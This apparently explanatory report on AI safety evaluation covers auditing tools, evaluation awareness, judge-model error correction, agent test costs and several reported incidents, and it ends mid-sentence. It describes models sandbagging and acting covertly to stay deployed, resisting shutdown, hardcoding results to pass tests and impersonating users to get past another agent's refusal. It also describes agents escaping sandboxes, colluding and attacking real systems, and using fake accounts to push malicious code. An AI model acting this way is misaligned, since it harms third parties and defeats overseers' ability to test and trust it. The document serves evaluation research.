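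The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on how many seeds give the subject a chance to misbehave. If ten of 111 seeds give a model a chance to lie and it lies in all ten, its average deception score is 0.09. Adding 70 seeds that offer no such chance lowers the average to 0.055, though the model is just as dishonest. Anthropic also ran its own and OpenAI's models without extended reasoning, to bring out more varied behaviour, so their scores may not apply when the same models reason before answering.

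### Measuring with Bloom

Bloom starts from a behaviour instead of a situation. The researcher describes the behaviour in a configuration file, with example transcripts if they have any, and the system builds a test in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and the examples, and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes detailed scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, including the user, the subject's system prompt and the available tools.
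3. **Rollout.** An auditor plays out each scenario with the subject until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches a maximum length. It cannot rewind.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. Another model then summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. This threshold includes clear cases and excludes milder ones. If five conversations score 8, 8, 2, 2 and 2, the elicitation rate is 40% and the average score is 4.4. If all five score 6, the rate is 0%, though the average is 6. Bloom can report both.

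Gupta and colleagues built tests for four behaviours, which took them a few days, and ran them on 16 models.

| Behaviour | Set-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional sycophancy | Five turns with a simulated user | Encouraging a user who believes they can talk to their pet by telepathy |
| Instructed long-horizon sabotage | Fifteen turns with simulated tools | Secretly raising the prices of certain flights while running an airline's system |
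| Self-preservation | Five turns with simulated tools | Resisting a shutdown or replacement |
| Self-preferential bias | One question | Choosing a research abstract as the best because the model supposedly wrote it |

The study ran 300 conversations per model for each behaviour, or 19,200 in total. If a model shows a behaviour in none of its 300 conversations, the 95% upper limit on its elicitation rate is about 1%, provided the conversations are independent. They may not be, because Bloom can generate several variations of the same scenario. When its diversity setting is 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains only ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each.

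In the sabotage test, unlike the other three, the system prompt tells the subject to carry out the hidden task. The test therefore measures whether a model can and will sabotage on request. A high score is a reason to worry about misuse and about how well the model could hide its actions, but it is not evidence that the model would sabotage anything unprompted.

### How far to trust an elicitation rate

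Nobody knows how often a commercial model flatters its users, so Bloom's results cannot be compared with a true rate. Gupta and colleagues instead used system prompts to give models ten known quirks, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm during a conversation, and hid these prompts from the auditor and the judge. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed at a similar rate.

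This test is fairly easy because a model told to flatter will usually do so openly. A model that has learned to conceal a behaviour is much harder to catch. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites AuditBench, a benchmark on which developers' current auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

The judge's scores were close to human scores. On 40 transcripts that the researchers had scored by hand, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, the highest of the 11 judge models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next with 0.75. With so few transcripts, the real figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly lie between 0.75 and 0.92. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations. The elicitation rate depends most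 on the judge's ability to tell clear cases from harmless ones, and Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two ends of the scale.

The choice of auditor can greatly change the results. When Opus 4.1 played out the scenarios for the quirk of growing enthusiasm, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one, compared with about 1 point when GPT-5 played out the same scenarios. An evaluator using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model was nearly normal. But GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical environments, so the best auditor depends on the behaviour being tested. The choice of model to write the scenarios matters too. For a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model.

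Changing the settings can also change how the subject models rank. Gupta and colleagues measured how consistently Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. Consistency was 0.66 across different numbers of example transcripts and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort by the auditor. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, in line with an earlier test by Anthropic, but the order of the other three varied.

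An elicitation rate describes how often a particular auditor, with particular settings, brings out a behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to always publish the auditor's configuration with the result. Running the same scenarios with two or three auditors would show how much the rate depends on the choice of auditor.

### Training a model to audit

Most auditors are general-purpose models following instructions. Rosu and Wang trained a model specifically to audit, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. They started with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and had it investigate other models, many of which had a hidden behaviour planted in their system prompts.

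Their first two rewards failed. One was a score, adapted from Petri, for how concerning the transcript looked. The auditor trained on it learned to press its subjects for confessions, and some of its audits broke down altogether. The other was an all-or-nothing reward, used on subjects with a planted behaviour, and it produced an aggressive, manipulative auditor. Between them, the two auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings and announce conclusions they had not established.

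A developer who relied on such an auditor could waste weeks on false alarms, or retrain a model to remove a fault that the auditor had provoked.

Comparing investigations in pairs worked better. A judge read two investigations of the same subject in the same scenario and chose the better one, so an auditor could not do well just by drawing an easy case. Rosu and Wang also found that they had to include subjects with nothing planted, because otherwise the auditor would have no incentive to learn to recognise them.

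In the best version, half of the training was on harmless subjects. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku also scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. It most often ran controlled experiments, changing one aspect of a scenario at a time to see how the subject's answers changed. The training also carried over to AuditBench, where fine-tuning had put the hidden behaviours into the models themselves.

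The auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1. If the scale runs to 100, as the other scores suggest, both models' audits still look quite artificial, and artificial conversations are easier for a subject to recognise as tests.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can undo the benefit of broad coverage. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p_use in real use and p_test when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share w of the audit's conversations. If the conversations it doesn't recognise resemble real use, the audit will measure

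w × p_test + (1 − w) × p_use.

A model might misbehave in 10% of real conversations but never in a test that it recognises. An audit would then measure a misbehaviour rate of 5.7% if the model recognised 43% of the tests, and 0.5% if it recognised 95%. Running ten times as many conversations would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. Adding new languages or kinds of harm wouldn't help either if the model recognised those tests just as often.

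Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests if they think there will be no real consequences. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark stated such awareness at the highest rate Apollo had seen. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model identified scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots" (tempting situations set up as traps). It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to stay deployed. The same post reports that evaluation awareness was METR's main concern in its review of Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6.

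The latest figures concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. For each audit transcript, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity looks for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test. A judge model then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness is linked to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of transcripts that reached this level:

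| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

A model that suspects a test might mention its suspicions and otherwise act as usual, so the 43% is not the share of transcripts in which the model hid bad behaviour. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it made the model look safer or less safe. In the formula above, the 43% is a rough guide to w, but an evaluator would also need p_test to estimate p_use.

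One way to estimate the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task that tempts a model to cheat. When the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

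The experiment covered a single, very obvious trap, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from working out that it is being tested. But the change for Fable 5.2 is large, and the model cheated on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. A low rate of cheating on obvious traps may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

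Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity. They find a pattern that distinguishes tests from other situations, suppress it, and run the audit again. If bad behaviour becomes more common, the model's awareness of being tested was probably reducing it. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, deception and important omissions increased modestly. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it works only as well as the pattern captures the model's recognition that it is being tested.

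Reading the model's written reasoning is simpler but less reliable. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not always state its awareness of being tested. A study of 32,000 responses from six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, found that the framing of a prompt predicted changes in refusals better than any awareness stated in the reasoning. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model can react to a test without mentioning it in the transcript.

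Training away a model's awareness that it is being evaluated has proved difficult. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a team that removed from its training data every example that mentioned an evaluation. The model's awareness still rose during a short training run.

### Making the tests more realistic

Evaluators can try to make tests harder for models to recognise. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of clues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Some are inherent in the scenario. For example, a test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give it unusual authority. Others are avoidable, such as a user who behaves oddly or tool results that contradict each other.

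Anthropic tried to remove the avoidable clues in two ways. It rewrote the seeds to include specific names and places, more background, and subtler opportunities for bad behaviour that came later in the conversation. It also added a realism classifier, a model that checks each message from the auditor before the subject sees it and requests a new version if the message seems implausible. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% reduction would take a model from mentioning a test in 40% of transcripts to mentioning one in about 21%.

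The figures cover only awareness that the models stated. Anthropic expected the changes to reduce unstated awareness too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Greater realism also made the results harder to interpret. Several models took less drastic action on their own initiative in the revised tests, but when the team read the transcripts, it found that some models had missed the opportunity because it now came late and among mundane details. A model that misses the opportunity can get the same score as one that notices it and chooses not to act, so an evaluator needs to check whether the model noticed it.

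With Bloom, evaluators can also discard questionable transcripts after the test. Gupta and colleagues removed conversations with Sonnet 4.5 that the judge had marked as unrealistic, invalid or showing awareness of being tested, and the elicitation rate for self-preferential bias rose slightly. But filtering misses any awareness that doesn't show in the transcript. It also changes the sample, since the remaining scenarios may be simpler or less serious than those removed.

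### Tests built from real conversations

The surest way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real conversations. For its production evaluations, OpenAI has a new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. In the replay experiment by Williams and colleagues, described earlier, GPT-5.2 could hardly tell such conversations from real traffic.

The method also solves a problem with elicitation rates, which depend on how many opportunities for deception the seed library's writers chose to include. A random sample of conversations contains these opportunities in roughly the proportion that users create them, so an evaluator can use the result to forecast how often users will encounter the behaviour, subject to the errors that Williams and colleagues found.

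Replays are much less useful for dangerous situations that rarely arise. Even a large sample may not contain one, whereas a Petri seed can create one directly. Replays also can't easily cover long tasks that use tools. Once the new model takes a different action from the old one, the recorded tool results no longer apply, and the rest have to be simulated.

Artificial scenarios written to look like production data may combine the two approaches. Ivanov, who developed a set of tests for scheming called LURE, reports making them indistinguishable from real data in this respect. He adds that models may come to suspect a test all the time, but he considers this acceptable because a model that can't tell tests from real use has no basis for behaving differently.

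### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit with no bad findings is good evidence about the behaviours and situations it covered, if the subject didn't recognise them as tests. It is much weaker evidence about behaviours that nobody specified. Petri can catch one of these only if a seed leads to a situation where it occurs and the judges notice it, even if none of their scoring dimensions describes it. A rare behaviour may also not occur in a model's 362 conversations.

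Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges this limit. Anthropic used an earlier model, Mythos 5, to check a draft of the safety findings against internal discussions. The review found that the list of the audit's blind spots omitted some known gaps, such as limited coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

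Monitoring real use can catch some of the behaviour that audits miss. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one case, another agent refused to post a review without direct orders from the user, so Fable 5.1 started a new agent and gave it instructions while posing as the user. Even if the model worked around restrictions as often in audit conversations as in real work, 362 audit conversations would have less than a 4% chance of including a case.

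A simulated audit can also find a tendency without showing how far the model would take it. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour better than that of most earlier Claude models, but noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later gave the model a hacking exercise with real internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

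Anthropic traced this and some other incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) points out that earlier system cards had already described both tendencies. But those findings had not led Anthropic to expect the consequences. After the incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

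Newer models behaved better when tested after the incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognised they were being tested. The test results are compatible with both explanations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two related limitations: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

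Even a search through existing transcripts can miss cases. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

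## Grading results and running tests at scale

Once an evaluator has enough test items, how much a testing programme can cover depends largely on the cost of running the tests and grading the results. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, which would have taken one person working full time nearly 400 years at five minutes per transcript. For agents, coverage also depends on whether the tests can run without harming anyone.

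### Programs, people and judge models as graders

The cheapest grader is a program that compares an answer with a key or checks an agent's output, such as whether repaired software passes its tests. It gives the same result every time, but it can reject correct work, as the checkers in VerifierBench did, or accept bad work. For example, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found agents that had typed plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

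People can grade almost anything, including legal advice and long reports, but they are expensive and they disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly, yet Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with its labels only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels. Guessing would get 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than chance.

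A judge model costs much less than an expert and can grade answers that a simple program cannot. It receives the item, the answer and a scoring guide, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score or label. Its errors tend to follow patterns. When judges compare two answers, many favour the first one, and they often favour the longer one even if the extra text adds nothing. Earlier experiments showed that some judges also favour models from their own family or pass too many wrong answers on hard tasks.

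Evaluators can reduce the effect of order by running each comparison in both orders and counting only the verdicts that stay the same, which doubles the amount of grading. Asking one judge the same question five times is less useful, because the judge can make the same mistake every time. Evaluators also can't trust a failure rate just because the judge's scores correlate highly with human scores, as those of Bloom's judge do. A judge can rank transcripts correctly and still place too many of them above the threshold for failure.

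### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 700 of them, or 7%, as failures. On transcripts that people have labelled, it catches 90% of the real failures (its sensitivity, Se) and clears 95% of the good answers (its specificity, Sp). If the true failure rate is r, the share of transcripts it flags will be

q = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r).

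The first term is the real failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for r gives

r = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 2.4%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, about 235 transcripts contain real failures. The judge catches 212 of these and also flags 488 of the 9,765 good ones. About 70% of its flags are false, and a developer who published the 7% would be reporting about three times the true failure rate.

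The correction depends on how well the evaluator knows the judge's error rates. If the 5% false-alarm rate comes from 10 mistakes on 200 good transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. The formula gives a failure rate of 4.6% if the false-alarm rate is 3%, and zero if it is 7%, because false alarms alone would then account for every flag. With 2,000 good transcripts and the same share of mistakes, the estimated failure rate would lie between about 1.2% and 3.5%.

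It is often better to label the judge's flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. Suppose the budget allows for 500 human labels. A random sample of that size would contain only about 12 failures. If people instead label 200 flagged and 300 unflagged transcripts, the estimate becomes

r = 0.07 × (failure share among flagged) + 0.93 × (failure share among unflagged).

In this example, the true shares give 0.07 × 30.3% + 0.93 × 0.25%, again about 2.4%. The margin of error is roughly 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 when 500 items are chosen at random for labeling. This method also avoids having to estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is hard with few known failures to test it on.

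False alarms make up a larger share of flags as failures become rarer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after it replies. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 93% of the flags would be false. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it includes that classifier's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues use the method to monitor real users, but the same arithmetic applies to tests for rare behaviour.

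An evaluator comparing several models also needs labels for each model. Suppose two models both fail 2.4% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of one model's good answers and 7% of the other's, perhaps because the second writes longer replies. The measured failure rates will be about 7% and 9%, and the second model will wrongly appear less safe.

### What agent tests cost

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 agent runs cost roughly $40,000, about as much as the commercial model fees for HELM, which ran millions of queries. An agent run costs more than a query because the agent works in many steps, and the model has to read the growing record of that work as it goes.

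The average run cost $1.84, but costs varied widely between benchmarks. One evaluation cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate websites. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, also affects the cost of running a test. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Paying for more reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

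Figures from 2026 are similar. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. Seven or all eight of these come from HAL's collection, depending on the selection.

*EarlyEval* (2026) reports, from a public leaderboard for software agents, that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, costs several hundred dollars, and that one through SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model listed. The paper proposes predicting each run's outcome from its early steps and stopping the run there. This makes scoring cheaper, but testers would miss anything harmful that an agent would have done late in the run.

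Setting a low spending limit per run is risky too. AISI reported in 2026 that modest limits on computing understate what models can do in cybersecurity tests, and it has since used larger budgets for software, mathematics and healthcare tasks. An evaluator with $40,000 can buy 20,000 runs at $2 or 400 runs at $100. If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.015% for the $2 runs and 0.75% for the $100 runs. However, the lower bound from the $2 runs applies only to what an agent does in a short time.

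Comparing agents with people adds the cost of human baselines. The 1,320 tasks in GDPval take a professional an average of seven hours each, so attempting every task once would take 9,240 hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, that would cost about $550,000. Evaluators can reuse a baseline for later models, but a new task, language or set of tools may require a new baseline.

### What a final score hides

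Many agent tests report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so pass@k is useful when an attacker can keep trying. But *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by AISI staff, points out that models with similar pass rates can differ in how often they misreport progress or take disruptive actions. Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details.

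A low score may also have little to do with ability. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a rerun of the test in which the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher, although leaving out the slow tasks may have favoured it.

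Shared software makes such tests cheaper to run and easier to compare. AISI's open-source platform Inspect runs evaluations and records what the model does. HAL's software cut the time to set up a benchmark from up to a week of one person's work to a few hours, and it runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once. Using the same software matters because small changes in method can have a large effect on the results, as AISI reports from joint testing exercises with other countries. But a faulty component affects everyone who uses it. For example, an agent in the official software for TAU-bench, a customer service test, had actual test items among its worked examples, and Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs.

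They found the leak by having a language model search the transcripts. AISI built a tool for this, Inspect Scout, with the company Meridian Labs. Its scanners search thousands of transcripts for signs such as refusals, calls to tools that don't exist, or remarks about being tested. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises evaluators to read some transcripts themselves before designing a scanner, and then to check its results against human labels. For subjective questions, such as whether an output is harmful, it suggests having several people do the labelling.

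Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, builds on Inspect Scout to reconstruct a single long run. It uses two kinds of scanner (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as when an agent delegated work or how many tokens it used, without calling a language model. Judged scanners use a language model to label each step with an activity from a list the evaluator defined. Transect puts the results on one timeline and links each label to the passage it is based on, so a reviewer can check the label.

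Pilditch and colleagues tried this on an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, which had to solve a machine-learning problem and write a paper about it. The agent launched 79 sub-agents and generated 13 million tokens. At the September 2025 prices that HAL used, from $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 to $75 for Claude Opus 4.1, that output would cost between $130 and $975, excluding input.

Writing and reviewing the manuscript used about three-quarters of the tokens. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses. Public registries confirmed 20 of the paper's 46 references and had matching titles for another 8, but the other 18 were unconfirmed. A human-written paper on the same problem had 4 unconfirmed references out of 69. A single grade for the finished manuscript could easily have failed to reflect any of this.

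The labels are less certain than the token counts. Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of outputs, but Pilditch and colleagues stress that consistency does not make a label correct. The agent being judged was also Opus 4.7. Each output could have only one main label, so the labels may miss hypotheses the agent formed while doing something else. There was also only one run, which is too little to show how the agent usually works.

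### When agents under test acted on real systems

Reading a transcript afterwards cannot undo what an agent has done. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the program that scored their test worked.

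The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts, as described earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in the three incidents the company first found, Claude reached the internet while working in or with an outside evaluator's test environment. Claude did not have to break out, because the environment had internet access by mistake. In AISI's incident, disclosed on 4 August, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that these agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

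Running more tests creates more chances for such an incident. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. If that rate applied elsewhere, 1,000 similar runs would have a 2% chance of producing at least one incident, and 100,000 runs would have an 88% chance. The real risk depends on the environment, since one wrong setting can affect every run in it.

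AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, eight weeks after the disclosure, that most testing could resume. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring runs as they happen, and reconsidered the design of its tests and their environments. The tighter internet controls make the tests less realistic. AISI had originally allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so results from a sealed environment may understate what a model could do for them.

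Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers of models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow several rules:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
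- Have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

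Checking that tasks are solvable also makes the scores more accurate, because an impossible task would otherwise count as the model's failure. Monitoring is harder to do without disrupting tests. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of actions and ends the run each time, it will stop more than 99% of runs that last 500 actions. To lose no more than 5% of them, it can wrongly block only about one action in 10,000. The stopped runs are also likely to be unusual, so leaving them out could bias the results.

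Investigating an incident can cost more than a large test suite. METR estimates that its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, ten times HAL's whole budget. Three investigators also spent six days at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three later incidents, in October 2026, in which agents in an outside alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.

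### Anthropic's recommendations for safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. It starts from the point that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The grader has to consider whether a reply makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be.

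Under this definition, a test should include innocent requests that carry a risk, such as a parent asking for the right dose of a drug, as well as requests for something harmful. A benchmark that rewards only refusals can't grade the innocent requests properly, because refusing to give the parent the correct dose may make harm more likely. These prompts are easy to write, but the grader has to know the correct dose. Covering more of them takes more expert time, or a judge model that experts have checked on that subject.

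Taking severity into account also affects how evaluators report results. If one model gives slightly careless advice in 2% of conversations and another gives lethal advice in 0.5%, evaluators should not rank them by those percentages alone. Separate rates for each level of severity would be more informative, but evaluators then need enough transcripts and human labels for each level.

Reports also need to limit their claims to what the test measured. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model could help someone fix a failed experiment, which may require different skills. A testing programme that treated the result as evidence of both abilities would look broader than it was, however accurately it graded the answers.

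## Choosing what to test and dividing the work

A test is worth running only if some result would change what somebody does next. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, starts from this principle in its advice to evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA tells them to identify the decision their work will inform, whom it is for, and which results would change that decision. They should then run light tests and go deeper only where these find something. Developers and regulators follow similar rules, all of which leave some things untested.

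### Selecting risks by severity

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they track and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, narrows the field in four steps:

1. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be sudden or impossible to repair, and beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021. Finally, tests must be able to measure the capability.
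2. Each tracked category has thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat.
3. Automated tests serve as cheap proxies. OpenAI decides beforehand which score would indicate that a model may have reached the threshold.
4. A model that reaches this score may go on to a "deep dive", such as probing by experts or a laboratory study. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence.

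Only three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Screening like this can save a lot of money. Suppose a quick test costs $5,000, a laboratory study costs $500,000, and a company has 20 model versions to check. Studying all of them would cost $10 million. If the company studies only the four that the quick test flags, the total is $2.1 million. But each stage can miss versions that are over the threshold. If the quick test flags 90% of those versions, and the study confirms 90% of the ones flagged, the company will catch only 81% of them.

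A company can also skip the expensive stage by assuming that its model has the dangerous capability. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, without definitive evidence that it did, and applied the corresponding safeguards. This is cautious, but it works only as long as the company has safeguards it is willing to apply.

Proxy tests stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had scored near the maximum on its tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and had beaten the human baselines. That left Apollo less sure of where the model's abilities end, because such a score shows that a model has passed the threshold the test was built for, but not by how much.

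Some thresholds have no good proxy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which no set of test questions can measure directly. Much of the internal evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

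*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind this kind of selection. The developer must have thought of all the important threats, the proxy tasks must track the real danger, and the testers must have brought out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to make developers state and justify them, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Requiring justification would be very demanding, since nobody can show that a list of threats is complete. Stating the assumptions would take little effort, though, and would let outsiders see which ones a verdict of "below the threshold" depends on.

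Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense for a framework built on thresholds, but it also excludes risks for which nobody has developed a good test. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version does not, although harmful manipulation is on the EU's list of main risks.

### Reusing results from an earlier model

The EU list comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must rigorously evaluate each systemic risk, and popular benchmarks alone are not enough, because they have no questions on several of the Code's categories. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the standard as internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (somebody else can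 obtain the same result). The Code also requires signatories to bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Doing all this for every new model would be slow, so the Code, as published in July 2025, has an exception for models that resemble one already judged safe. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk on three conditions:

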